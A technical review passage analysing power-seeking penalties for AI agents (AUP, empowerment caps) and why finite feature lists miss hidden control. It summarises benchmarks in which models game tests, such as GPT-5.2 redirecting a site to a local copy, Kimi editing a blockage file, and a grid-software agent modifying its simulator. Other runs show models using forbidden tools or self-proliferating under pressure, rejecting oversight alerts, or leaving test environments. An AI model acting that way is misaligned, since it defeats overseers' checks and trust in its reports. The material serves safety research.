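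An agent whose feasible set is the ball can raise one feature by a full unit, or all 100 by a tenth of a unit each. An agent whose feasible set is the cube can raise all 100 by a full unit at once. An agent might move from the ball to the cube by acquiring enough processors to run many copies of itself, and this gain would not show up in a measurement that uses only goals about single features.

The choice of goals can matter more than their number. On average, the cube reaches about eight times as far as the ball in a random direction, so a single goal with random weights on all 100 features would almost certainly reveal a difference that can't be detected with the 200 separate goals. This is a good reason to include random goals, as the early AUP experiments did.

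Random goals are a poor way to detect a specialised ability. Suppose an agent whose feasible set is the ball gains the ability to go twice as far in one direction. The attainable value rises only for goals within 60 degrees of that direction. A third of all directions are that close when there are two features, but only about one in 20 million are when there are 100. With 100 features, a designer would therefore need at least 20 million goals to be sure of detecting every ability of this kind. The 200 single-feature goals would detect the ability if its direction involved three features equally, but not if it involved four or more equally.

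POWER can in principle average over every direction instead of a finite sample. If the distribution of goals covers all directions, gaining the specialised ability always raises the average. But with 100 features and goals drawn evenly from all directions, the increase is less than two parts in a billion. Anyone estimating the average from a few thousand goals would probably miss it.

### How many goals would be enough?

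A covering argument gives a general guarantee. Suppose that two feasible sets both lie within distance 1 of the same centre, and that each goal is a direction of length 1. Write h_F(u) for how far set F extends from the centre in direction u. Moving the goal by a distance ε can change this extent by at most ε. If the designer has measured a goal v within ε of u, and the two sets F and G agree on v, then

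$$|h_F(u)-h_G(u)|\le |h_F(u)-h_F(v)|+|h_G(v)-h_G(u)|\le 2\varepsilon$$

Measuring enough goals that every possible direction lies within ε of one of them therefore limits the hidden difference to 2ε. The difficulty is the number of goals this takes, which grows roughly as

$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d-1}$$

where d is the number of features. With ε = 0.1, this is 10 for two features, 100 for three, a billion for ten and 10⁹⁹ for a hundred. The formula leaves out constant factors that make the true numbers larger. Covering all the directions in two dimensions, for example, takes 32 goals.

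For some shapes, the guarantee allows a much larger difference than the actual one. For the disc and the 16-sided polygon, it allows about 0.4, while the actual difference is 0.02. But the guarantee cannot be improved much in general, because a long, thin triangle and its longest side can agree on every measured goal and still differ by about ε in a direction between two measured goals.

The argument also treats every shape as possible, but a real agent's abilities are related. A robot that learns to open one office door can probably open the others, so the attainable values of many goals will rise together. If most gains in power affect a few known directions, a designer could detect nearly all of them with a small set of goals. This may help explain why AUP could work with a single learned goal in a video game. The covering argument shows how much a designer would have to measure without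 knowing how abilities are related.

### The case for billions of variables

The example of the unlisted switch assumes that the agent can gain control without affecting anything on the list. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that no agent can gain great power this way. An AI that took over a large part of the economy would need energy, equipment and cooperation from people, and acquiring them would change prices, electricity use and the amount of light visible at night. A list with enough variables of different kinds should capture some of these changes, even if nobody listed the AI's particular method.

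Each combination of the variables' values defines a cell of possible worlds, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. Armstrong and Levinstein expect each added variable to make it harder for the AI to find a harmful plan that goes unnoticed, because the plan must leave every variable undisturbed.

A very long list of variables is more practical than it sounds, partly because the variables don't need careful definitions. For example, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange could be defined as whatever signal arrives along a particular wire. In a world without the exchange, the wire might carry noise, but the signal would still help distinguish one world from another. Nobody has to measure billions of quantities either, since the AI estimates how its own activity would affect them.

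Armstrong and Levinstein define the comparison by imagining that a signal must pass through an unstable gas to switch the AI on, with a tiny chance of failure. The penalty compares the expected world if the signal gets through with the expected world if it doesn't. The list must exclude variables that directly reveal whether the AI is on, such as the AI's own electricity use. It can include a whole county's electricity use if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation. The list therefore omits one of the most direct signs that an AI is acquiring computing power until the amounts become large.

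The proposal is strongest against power that takes a lot of material or money to acquire. It seems much weaker against power that takes few resources to acquire and that the agent has not yet used. Copying a password need not affect air pressure or share prices. An adviser can gain a driver's trust by recommending the usual route, without changing the driver's journeys. These gains might become visible when the agent uses them, but the penalty was meant to act before then.

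Armstrong and Levinstein themselves say that an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and set all the variables to whatever values it wanted, so they intend the list to catch the AI before it begins to make sweeping changes. They also accept that an AI might think of a loophole that its designers cannot.

Lengthening the list also affects the arithmetic of their penalty, which is the largest change in the probability of any one cell:

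$$R=\max_{w}\,\big|P(V_w\mid X)-P(V_w\mid \neg X)\big|$$

Here X means that the AI is on, ¬X that it is off, and V_w is the list of values in world w. Suppose the list has one on-off variable, and the AI raises the probability that it is on from 50% to 90%, so R is 0.4. Now add ten independent variables that are each on half the time and that the AI doesn't affect. Each cell splits into 1,024 smaller ones, and R falls to about 0.0004. The AI's effect is the same, but the longer list makes its penalty about a thousand times smaller.

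Armstrong and Levinstein offer this formula only as one option. Total variation is the largest change in the probability of any event, including events that cover many cells. It stays at 0.4 in this example and never falls when the list grows. But trivial effects can make it too high. If there are a billion independent on-off variables and the AI shifts each from 50% to 50.01%, the total variation is above 0.99, close to its maximum of 1. This matters because almost any action has small effects on many things. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that the problem is smaller for weaker predictors, because an AI that can't predict such effects will assign nearly the same probabilities whether it is on or off.

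They also suggest replacing the variables with a large set of utility functions and penalising the largest difference the AI's presence makes to the expected value of any of them. Unlike AUP's sum, this penalty doesn't let a big effect on one goal disappear among millions of goals that hardly change. The AI could help choose functions that represent what people might care about, but the designer would then depend on its choice, and a finite set would still leave directions untested.

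### Does incomplete evaluation always distort behaviour?

Two papers from 2026 make broader arguments that finite specifications fail. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, consider an agent whose work has N dimensions of quality, such as accuracy and clarity, while its evaluators score only K of them. The agent has a fixed budget of effort to divide among the dimensions, with diminishing returns to effort on each. It acts as if dimension i had the weight

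$$\tilde w_i=\begin{cases}\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if evaluators score it}\\(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if they do not}\end{cases}$$

where w is how much the designer values the dimension, r is the reward for it, and λ is how far the agent responds to the evaluation rather than to the designer's own aims. Wang and Huang prove that if λ is between 0 and 1 and every dimension gets some effort, the agent puts less effort than the designer would want into every unscored dimension.

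Suppose two dimensions are equally valuable, quality is the square root of effort, and λ is 0.5. Evaluators score only the first dimension, with a reward of 1. The weights are then 1 and 0.5. With ten units of effort, the agent spends eight on the scored dimension and two on the other. Total quality is about 5% lower than with the best split, which is five on each.

Their second result is about agents that use tools. Each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, and so does some fraction α of the pairs of tools, because the agent can combine them well or badly. With T tools there are at least

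$$T+\alpha\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

dimensions. If the budget for evaluation grows more slowly than the square of T, the share of dimensions it covers falls towards zero. Suppose every pair matters and evaluators can afford five dimensions per tool. They can cover 50 of 55 dimensions for ten tools, 500 of 5,050 for a hundred, and about 1% for a thousand.

Wang and Huang conclude that the distortion therefore keeps getting worse, but this doesn't follow from the model. If evaluators score nothing, all the weights shrink by the same factor and the agent divides its effort exactly as the designer would want. The effect of lower coverage depends on what happens to the reward. The following figures extend the square-root example to many equally valuable dimensions:

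| Dimensions scored | Quality lost if the reward per scored dimension is constant | Quality lost if the total reward is constant |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 0% |
| Half | 5% | 11% |
| One in ten | 3.5% | 45% |
| One in 100 | 0.5% | 80% |

In the last column, the evaluators concentrate the same total reward on fewer and fewer dimensions, which pulls effort away from everything else. So falling coverage can be very harmful, but the fall alone doesn't show harm.

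Wang and Huang also argue that a single overall score controls only one dimension, however sophisticated the evaluator is. That is too strong, because the designer's own objective in their model is a single number that adds up every dimension. An agent rewarded with that number would have no reason to neglect any of them. A power penalty is incomplete because some variables relevant to power can't change it, not because it is a single number.

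Applying either the first result or Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems to hidden power requires an extra premise, that control over the omitted variables helps the agent earn reward. Neglecting those variables doesn't by itself give the agent power. For example, a support agent that stops checking its answers for clarity makes them worse without acquiring anything.

The result about tools also counts something different from features of power, because one feature can cover many pairs of tools. An account balance, for example, records money the agent spends through any of them. Wang and Huang say that correlations between dimensions reduce the distortion but eliminate it only if they are perfect. They also accept that their argument fails when evaluation covers every dimension, which they say formal verification might do. That exception corresponds to the closed world with a complete list.

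### How much information does a safe objective need?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent about human preferences to make its objective safe. The objective assigns a reward to each possible outcome, and the designer sets it before the agent learns what its environment is like. The agent then chooses the policy that earns the most reward in that environment.

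One of Marklund and colleagues' examples is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. These changes increase both its reward and the risk of a catastrophic blackout. They point out that designers could correct any one such failure after identifying it, but that there may be too many possible failures to list in advance.

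Doing nothing is safe in this example, and random actions probably are too, since an incompetent agent would struggle to get any code change accepted. Marklund and colleagues therefore call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between two reference points. The upper point is the performance an agent could achieve with no information about the world or people's preferences, and the lower is the performance of a capable agent that maximises an objective unrelated to those preferences.

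In the simplest version of their model, each outcome is independently safe with probability p_safe and attainable with probability p_att. To reach a safe outcome with probability at least V†, the objective must contain at least this much information about the designer's preferences:

$$\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\left[V^\dagger\log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{p_{\text{safe}}}+(1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-p_{\text{safe}}}\right]\text{ bits}$$

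The expression in brackets reflects how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. The factor in front is needed because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable, so the objective has to rank many safe ones in case some can't be attained. If one outcome in a million is attainable, the agent would have to go through about a million entries on average before finding one it can bring about.

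Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. The formula can also give much smaller numbers. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, one in a million is attainable and V† is 0.5, the bound is about four million bits, or half a megabyte. For the expression in brackets to reach a terabyte, the fraction of safe outcomes would have to be about 1 in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. That is conceivable if an outcome is a long string of raw data and nearly every possible string is catastrophic, but less plausible if outcomes are broad situations that people would recognise.

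This result depends heavily on independence, which means that an agent that learns one outcome is safe learns nothing about any other, even one that differs only in the wording of a log file. Marklund and colleagues relax this in a second theorem, which groups outcomes into cells. All the outcomes in a cell are equally good, but different cells are still independent. The contingency plan now has to list cells, and a broad cell could be attainable in almost every environment, which would make the factor in front close to 1. They argue that the factor could remain in the millions or billions, but only by assuming that outcomes in the same cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, an assumption they describe as extreme.

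The theorems also require the objective to be fixed before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues note that designers could do better by updating the objective as they watch the agent work, or by limiting the agent's capabilities.

This requirement limits which power penalties Marklund and colleagues' theorems directly cover. AUP's penalty depends on what the agent could attain in its actual environment, so the same outcome can carry a different penalty in a different environment. Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty also depends on the environment, because it uses a prediction of what would happen if the AI were off. The theorems therefore don't apply directly to either penalty, so they don't show whether either one works. They could apply to a simpler penalty that subtracts a fixed amount for each coin in the agent's final balance, because the designer can define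 that penalty as a reward for outcomes before knowing what the coins will buy.

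## How well have penalties with few features worked in experiments?

AUP has done well in small experiments, even though a finite set of auxiliary goals leaves some gains in power unmeasured. Its two main tests, from 2019 and 2020, measured side effects, the damage an agent does while pursuing its goal. More recent experiments measure who loses power when an AI assistant helps someone else, and test whether agents built on language models take more access or resources than their tasks need.

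### Five small worlds

*Conservative Agency* (2019) used five grid worlds, each with one possible side effect. Depending on the world, the agent could push a crate into a corner where it would get stuck, bump into a person, disable its own off-switch, put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt it came from, or stop a pallet on its way to someone. Turner and colleagues gave the agent a reward of 1 for completing its task and recorded a score of −2, hidden from the agent, if it caused the side effect.

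An ordinary learning agent caused the side effect in three of the five worlds. An AUP agent with a perfect model of the world achieved the best available outcome in all five. A version that learned by trial and error, without a model, still disabled the off-switch, as did a version penalized only for losses of attainable value.

AUP used 30 auxiliary goals by default, but five were enough in the crate world. Turner and colleagues argue that if the attainable values of different goals were unrelated, designers would have to draw an enormous number of random goals before finding one that discouraged side effects. They take the success of five as evidence that the values are correlated, meaning that an agent that loses some of its ability to pursue one goal usually loses some of its ability to pursue others.

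The experiments in these worlds tested AUP with few auxiliary goals, but not with few features. Each goal gave its own random reward to every state, so the reward depended on every feature of the state, including the crate, the person and the off-switch.

### One learned feature in a video game

The 2020 experiment is a better test of a penalty with few features. Turner and colleagues used SafeLife, a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent moves around the grid, creating and destroying cells. It earned reward for building grey cells in marked areas in three tasks, and for removing red cells in a fourth.

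The levels also contain patterns of green cells, which don't affect the reward. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the green patterns at the end of an episode with how they would have looked if the agent had done nothing.

A network compressed the agent's view of the game into one number, and the penalty's only auxiliary goal was to maximize that number. The researchers used a million training steps to estimate how much of this number an agent could attain, then froze the estimates. In most runs, they then trained the agent with the penalty for another 3.9 million steps while raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1. They compared it with an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

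| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Reward, compared with the unpenalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Building, easy levels | 27.8% | higher |
| Building, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Building, with random new cells appearing | 39% | 11% higher |
| Removing red cells | about 75% | about the same |

The penalty reduced side effects on every task, but by very different amounts. The results also depended on which levels the game generated. On easy building levels, the default settings left 27.8% of the side effects in the first set of runs and just over half in the second. In the main comparison, the researchers tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on.

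The researchers tried encoding the game in 4, 16 and 64 numbers. In most settings the longer encodings led to more side effects, although they might be expected to catch more damage. Goals built from them were harder to learn, so the estimates of attainable value were probably less accurate. However, when every episode took place in a new level, the 16-number encoding reduced side effects without reducing reward. Using four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than the researchers expected, and they had no firm explanation.

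A cruder penalty penalised the agent for every cell that differed from the start of the level. On two of the tasks it prevented more side effects than AUP, partly because it directly penalised changes to green cells, but the agent consistently earned less reward than with AUP. When new cells appeared at random, the agent usually earned no reward and wandered erratically.

Turner and colleagues again explain AUP's success by correlation. They suspect that destroying a pattern lowers attainable value for many goals at once, so measuring a single goal can be enough to detect the loss. But the choice of goal matters. When they replaced the learned encoding with a random weighting of the picture, AUP removed 48% of the side effects on the task with random new cells, but only slightly reduced them on the other tasks.

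### Why SafeLife doesn't test a search for omitted variables

In SafeLife, the green cells were mostly obstacles. Destroying them could save the agent a detour, but it didn't provide a substitute for an ability that the penalty discouraged. The agent therefore had little reason to look for control that the penalty would miss.

The agent trained for millions of steps against frozen estimates, which gave it a chance to exploit their errors. But the researchers scored only the green cells, and the game has no money to save, no helpers to build and no people to persuade. They acknowledge that in other environments an agent may have distant effects that its auxiliary values don't reflect.

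A correlation between goals can also disappear when an agent has more of a resource than the measured goals can use, as happens after the scheduling agent's fifth coin. An experiment that stopped at five coins would find a strong correlation between the agent's wealth and its measured power, and would not show that the correlation disappears with more coins.

### An assistant that ignores a bystander

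A more recent experiment does measure something the agent's objective leaves out, although the objective rewards power instead of penalising it. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an AI assistant on a five-by-five grid. The user and the bystander walk towards goals, and when either reaches a goal, a new goal appears elsewhere. Boxes can block their way, and the assistant can move the boxes.

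The researchers trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to work out the user's goal and help with it. Neither objective included the bystander's empowerment. The empowerment measure was narrow, estimating only how much information a person's next move gives about their own position three steps later.

The bystander counted as disempowered if its empowerment over the episode was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. Each row of the table covers 100 random layouts.

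| What the assistant can do | Disempowered when it maximises the user's empowerment | Disempowered when it pursues the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues examined layouts in which the bystander lost the most. An assistant that could only push boxes sometimes pushed them towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. One that could also pull boxes used them to make a narrow gap and then stood in it. In another layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start. The assistant never moved the box, because the user's goal never appeared there and freeing the bystander brought it no reward.

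The assistants that could freeze the bystander behaved very differently depending on their objective. When they pursued the user's inferred goal, they repeatedly froze the bystander near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest they did this because the bystander's movements interfered with that goal. The empowerment calculation assumes that the bystander moves at random, so an assistant using it had less reason to stop those movements.

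More capable assistants didn't always do more harm. Assistants that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander less often when they could move any box, perhaps because they had more ways to help the user without obstructing anyone. Under the empowerment objective, the bystander avoided a loss in 44% to 73% of layouts across the four conditions, which is a milder result than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, in which every omitted attribute falls to its minimum.

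The definition also counts any drop, however small, so these rates don't show how much power bystanders lost, and some of the smallest drops may be noise in the estimates. The experiment measured people's losses, not whether the assistant gained any lasting control for itself.

Adding the omitted variable, the bystander's empowerment, to the assistant's objective helped in some layouts. In a separate set of 110 layouts, an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106. Maximising the sum of both people's empowerment raised the bystander's in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals as a result. Yang and colleagues note that the designer would also have to decide how much weight to give each person and know what actions every bystander can take.

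### A fixed list of behaviours

Song and colleagues estimated the power of agents built on language models in a simulated administration site for an online shop, with the automatic login removed. Their estimate of empowerment rose sharply when an agent entered a valid username and stayed low when it entered an invalid one, although neither step earned any reward. The measure detected new access without a separate feature for logging in, but they used it only to observe agents and did not test it as a penalty.

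Tests of power-seeking in language models more often use a fixed list of behaviours. These behaviours serve as the features, so the tests don't count control that an agent gains in other ways.

SysAdmin's list has five categories: self-preservation, increasing autonomy, acquiring resources, modifying the environment without permission, and concealment. Azarm and colleagues gave each of the seven models a series of ten tasks, such as configuring a server, on an isolated Linux system. Some instructions included a threat to terminate the model if it passed too few tests, some included a warning that reviewers would look for shortcuts, and some included both or neither.

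A language model judge flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks for power-seeking, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of these judgements. After correction, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, 5.6%, and every other model was below 2%. Even the 5.6% may overstate the problem, because Gemini 2.5 Pro often saw the name of a later task in the queue, imagined its instructions and started work, which looks more like confusion than an attempt to gain power.

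The correction could also miss cases of power-seeking, because the reviewers checked only a sample of the 2,749 tasks that the judge hadn't flagged. They found none in the sample, and Azarm and colleagues assumed that the rest had none either.

The models showed some behaviours outside the five categories much more often. In some runs, the researchers sent a security alert telling the model to abandon its task, with a verification code that the original instructions had mentioned. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused to comply in about 40% of runs. Opus argued that the alerts were fraudulent because they arrived as user messages instead of system messages. That suspicion isn't unreasonable, and the researchers had no way to send Claude a system message mid-conversation. But their definition of power-seeking includes evading oversight, so these refusals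 could easily have counted under different categories.

Specification gaming (satisfying the test without doing the task) was also more common than power-seeking in some models. GPT-5-mini, for example, averaged 0.089 for specification gaming and 0.008 for power-seeking on a scale from 0 to 1.

In one case, GPT-5.2 had to restore a connection to an outside website. It set up a local web server with a copy of the page that the test expected, then changed the system's address file so that requests for the real site went to the copy. The judge gave this a score of 1 for specification gaming and 0 in all five power-seeking categories. It had detected the changes to the system, but its rules allowed it to count each behaviour in only one category. The power-seeking scores therefore don't show that the model had taken control of where those requests went.

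### What happens when the permitted route fails

Two other benchmarks give an agent a permitted way to do its task and a forbidden shortcut. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in 5,874 scenarios about cybersecurity, biological and chemical hazards, and self-proliferation. Self-proliferation includes copying oneself, acquiring resources and dominating other agents. The instructions name the forbidden tool and explain the harm it would do. The permitted tool always returns an error, so only the forbidden one can finish the task.

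If the model doesn't use the forbidden tool, it receives up to 12 increasingly urgent messages about problems such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. Before any of these messages, the models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios on average. By the end of the sequence, the average was 46.9%, with individual models ranging from 10.5% (OpenAI's o3) to 79% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). In the self-proliferation scenarios alone, the range was from 8.8% for o3 to 90.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

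In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested ten models on seven office-style computer tasks. In one task, a team is about to run out of cloud-computing credits. The agent can reduce the team's usage or request an extension, but it also has a tool that can take another team's credits without the finance department's approval. Each task had eight versions, which differed in ways such as whether the instructions allowed the shortcut and whether the official route worked.

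| | Azarm and colleagues | Sehwag and colleagues | Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 7 | 12 | 10 |
| Size | 2,800 tasks | 5,874 scenarios | 1,680 runs |
| What counts | five categories of behaviour | using one forbidden tool | a known shortcut for each task |
| Does the permitted route work? | yes, in principle | never | in seven of eight versions |
| Who or what scores it | a language model, corrected by people | a record of tool use | automatic checks, with two manual additions |
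| Main result | 0 to about 5% per model | 46.9% on average, under pressure | 5.1% overall |

The percentages in the last row measure different things. Sehwag and colleagues count a scenario if the model uses the forbidden tool even once in up to 156 turns, while Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues include versions of their tasks in which the shortcut is useless. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also warn against comparing their rate with another benchmark's, which uses different definitions.

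Whether the permitted route works seems to explain part of the difference. In the basic version of the office tasks, models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs (about 2%). When the permitted route was blocked, they took the shortcut in 37 runs (about 18%). Telling them that success was critical made no difference. Most of the cases came from a few models and tasks, and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of them.

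When the instructions permitted the shortcut, models in the same benchmark took it in about 8% of runs where it was useful and about 0.5% of runs where it was useless. This fits the condition that a penalty can push an agent towards extra control only if the agent has some use for that control.

The automatic scoring also marked as invalid two runs in which Kimi K2.6 took an unexpected route, and the researchers added them to the total by hand. In one, the official route was blocked, and the model edited the file that recorded the blockage so that the route appeared to be open. In the other, it stopped a background service, which made the official tool fall back to a different way of working. The checks also counted as shortcuts two runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had apparently only read a file, using a command that contained a word the checks associated with writing.

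Sehwag and colleagues also found that models used forbidden tools more often when the tools had harmless-sounding names. Average use under pressure rose from 46.9% to 64.2%, and o4-mini's rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, even though the tools did the same things and the instructions still explained the harm. Some models therefore seem to avoid dangerous-sounding names more reliably than harmful actions. A model trained on a list of clearly labelled violations might likewise learn the labels better than the behaviour they describe.

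### Testing with a list and training against one

These benchmarks only measure models' behavior, so a category missing from a list leads researchers to underestimate a problem but doesn't change what the model does. If developers subtract the same scores from a model's reward during training, the missing category can also affect what the model learns. A penalty on SysAdmin's five categories would discourage a model from giving itself extra permissions but, under the judge's rules, not from redirecting a website to pass a test. If redirecting the website earned reward, training could make such redirects more common. A low rate of the listed behaviors before such training is therefore weak evidence about what the model would do afterwards.

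Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues came somewhat closer to testing a penalty in a small follow-up, though they changed only the instructions and tools. They gave two Gemini models three tasks with the official route blocked. Without any new safeguard, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. This fell to 4 of 18 with a general reminder to report problems instead of breaking policy, and also with an explicit rule about the shortcut. Adding a tool for reporting the blocked route had the same effect, and using it counted as completing the task.

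With the reporting tool, each of the other 14 runs ended in an accepted report. Evidently, a safeguard can move an agent towards a harmless substitute if one is available and earns the same credit. In some of the remaining violations, Gemini 3 Flash switched on a setting that overrode a maintenance pause, finished the work, and switched the setting off again. The benchmark's checks detected this, but a measure of only the final settings would have missed it.

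None of these studies trains an agent with a penalty on its measured power and then tests whether it gains control over resources the measure omits. A limited search, mainly of papers posted since June 2025, found no experiment that does this, although one may exist, especially in older work.

In *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026), agents learned to maximise their own empowerment instead of being penalised for it. Playing Crafter, a survival game, they gathered a variety of materials, which they could later use to make tools and build houses. An empowerment measure can therefore increase when an agent gains resources, even before it spends them, at least in a game where those resources soon open up new actions.

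## Which approaches avoid a feature list, and what do they cost?

A designer who can't list every feature that matters has four main alternatives. They can limit the agent's influence over the world as a whole, penalise it for getting better at its own task, remove its reason to control particular variables, or measure people's power instead of the agent's. All four rely on a model of the world, so none helps much with a variable the model leaves out. They differ in which other gaps they close and how much useful work they prevent.

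### A cap on total influence

Leaving the cabinet off the list of features lowered the office robot's empowerment by one bit. Dropping a feature can never raise empowerment. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory. Anyone who sees the full state can work out any feature from it, so the feature can't reveal more about the agent's actions than the full state does. If φ is any feature or list of features, and C is a cap on the agent's empowerment over the full state, then

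$$I(\phi(S');A\mid s)\;\le\; I(S';A\mid s)\;\le\; C$$

The cap therefore covers every feature of the state, including those nobody thought of.

It also limits how much difference any choice can make. Take two actions, a and b, that lead to the distributions P_a and P_b over later states, and suppose the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between them. If M is the average of the two distributions, the information that the outcome gives about the coin is

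$$\tfrac12 D(P_a\,\Vert\,M)+\tfrac12 D(P_b\,\Vert\,M)\;\le\; C$$

where D is relative entropy, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Pinsker's inequality states that D is at least twice the square of the total variation, if one measures information in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Since M lies halfway between P_a and P_b, its total variation from each is half the total variation between them. The left side is therefore at least half the square of the total variation between P_a and P_b, which gives

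$$\lVert P_a-P_b\rVert_{TV}\;\le\;\sqrt{2C}$$

One of the two actions can be doing nothing. With a cap of 0.02 nats, no action changes the probability of any event by more than 20 percentage points compared with doing nothing, as long as the event leaves a trace in the state at the end of the horizon. This bound is nearly exact for an event that is about as likely as not, because raising its probability from 40% to 60% takes 0.0201 nats. The cap allows a smaller change for events that would otherwise never happen.

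| Cap on empowerment | Limit on the change in any event's probability | Highest probability of an event that would otherwise never happen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 nats | 6 points | 0.5% |
| 0.02 nats | 20 points | 5.3% |
| 0.1 nats | 45 points | 25% |
| 0.5 nats | no limit | 87% |

A cap like this covers variables that serve only unmeasured ends, since it doesn't distinguish between ends. It also helps with slow accumulation. Two coins and three coins are different states, so the choice to save a coin counts immediately, even if the agent can't buy anything for a long time.

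### What the cap costs

The biggest drawback is that the agent can hardly do anything. A choice between two actions with reliably different results carries one bit, or 0.69 nats, and the general bound is uninformative from 0.5 nats upwards. A robot that can reliably decide whether to deliver a parcel is already over that limit, so this form of Marklund and colleagues' suggestion to limit an agent's capabilities would rule out even that robot.

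A looser cap permits useful work but gives little protection, because information doesn't measure importance. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), which discusses penalising empowerment, gives the example of a button that cuts electrical power to a million houses. Choosing whether to press it counts as only one bit. But if someone writes down everything the agent does, the agent has maximum empowerment, even though the notes may affect nothing else. This matters in practice because developers often log what AI agents do. Monitoring an agent raises its measured power if the log is part of the state, but leaving the log out makes it an omitted variable.

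The usual definition of empowerment can also miss an agent's ability to react. Suppose a safe displays a random three-digit code, the agent types a code, and the keypad then clears. Any code the agent chooses in advance opens the safe one time in a thousand, so the agent's empowerment over fixed sequences of actions is only about 0.008 nats. An agent that reads the display can open the safe every time. To cover this case, A must stand for the agent's choice of policy instead of a fixed sequence of actions. The inequalities still hold, but there are far more policies than sequences to consider.

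Small effects also add up, as they do under a cap on an adviser's influence. If the cap applies to each day separately, the agent can eventually make a permanent disaster almost certain. A single cap for the agent's whole period of use would avoid this, but the designer would have to predict the agent's effects over that period.

Using a penalty instead of a hard cap would leave more room for useful work, but an agent can lower its empowerment by destroying options. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes an agent that breaks a vase to remove its option of breaking it later. A robot could exploit the same weakness by building Armstrong's helper. Once it starts an independent machine it can't redirect, it has fewer ways to affect the future than before, so its measured power falls. A cap can cover the helper if the designer enforces it from outside, by restricting what the robot can build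 or connect to before the robot starts. The choice between building a helper and not building one then counts towards the cap, as long as the horizon is long enough to include what the helper does.

The inequality also covers only features of the modelled state, so the cap misses a supply account that the world model lacks.

### Estimating the influence of language-model agents

Nobody can enumerate the states of the web, so a designer who wants to cap a language-model agent's influence would have to estimate it. Song and colleagues developed the closest existing tool. They used records of agents at work to train networks to pick out the text an agent would see later when it is mixed with texts from other runs. The networks produce two scores, one based only on what the agent sees now and one that also uses the action it takes. If knowing the action makes the later text easier to identify,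 the action had some influence, and the average difference between the scores is the estimate of that influence.

Agents with higher estimated empowerment mostly performed better. When the researchers stopped an agent from reasoning step by step before acting in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, its estimated empowerment fell from 0.29 bits to 0.09, and its reward fell too. In tests of four models on four simulated websites, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94 on three sites. There was no clear relationship on the fourth, an online shop, possibly because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. With all four sites combined, the correlation was only 0.39.

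Estimated empowerment can rise even when an agent is failing its tasks. In a customer-service test where every model did badly, smaller models' estimates rose because they invented invalid commands and got back a variety of error messages. On a simulated copy of Reddit, one model's estimate rose because it left the test environment for real websites in 40% of its runs. That increase is an error if the estimate is meant to measure competence, but a safety monitor arguably should react when an agent reaches places it isn't supposed to go.

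The login experiment also gives mixed support. GPT-4o found the credentials and logged in in 137 of 182 runs. Valid entries averaged 0.27 bits and invalid ones −0.09 bits. Real information can't be negative on average, so the approximation was off by at least 0.09 bits for invalid entries. When the researchers analyzed usernames and passwords separately, the difference between valid and invalid entries was statistically significant only for passwords.

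These estimates couldn't enforce a cap, because a cap requires an upper bound on the agent's potential influence. An agent that rarely uses its access gets a low score, even if it could do a lot with that access. Song and colleagues also note that empowerment doesn't capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions, which is the kind an adviser has.

### Penalising an agent for getting better at its own task

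Turner's 2020 proposal to measure attainable value for the agent's own task is less restrictive than a cap. The final version of his penalty is

$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\!\big(\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s_a)]-\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s_\varnothing)],\;0\big)}{V^*_R(s)-Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

Here R is the task reward, s_a is the state after the agent takes action a, and s_∅ is the state after it does nothing for one step. The numerator measures how much the action increases the agent's ability to earn task reward in the future. It excludes reward the agent collects immediately, so the agent isn't penalized just for receiving reward for finished work. It also excludes decreases, so the agent can use up an opportunity without a penalty. The denominator is what the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step.

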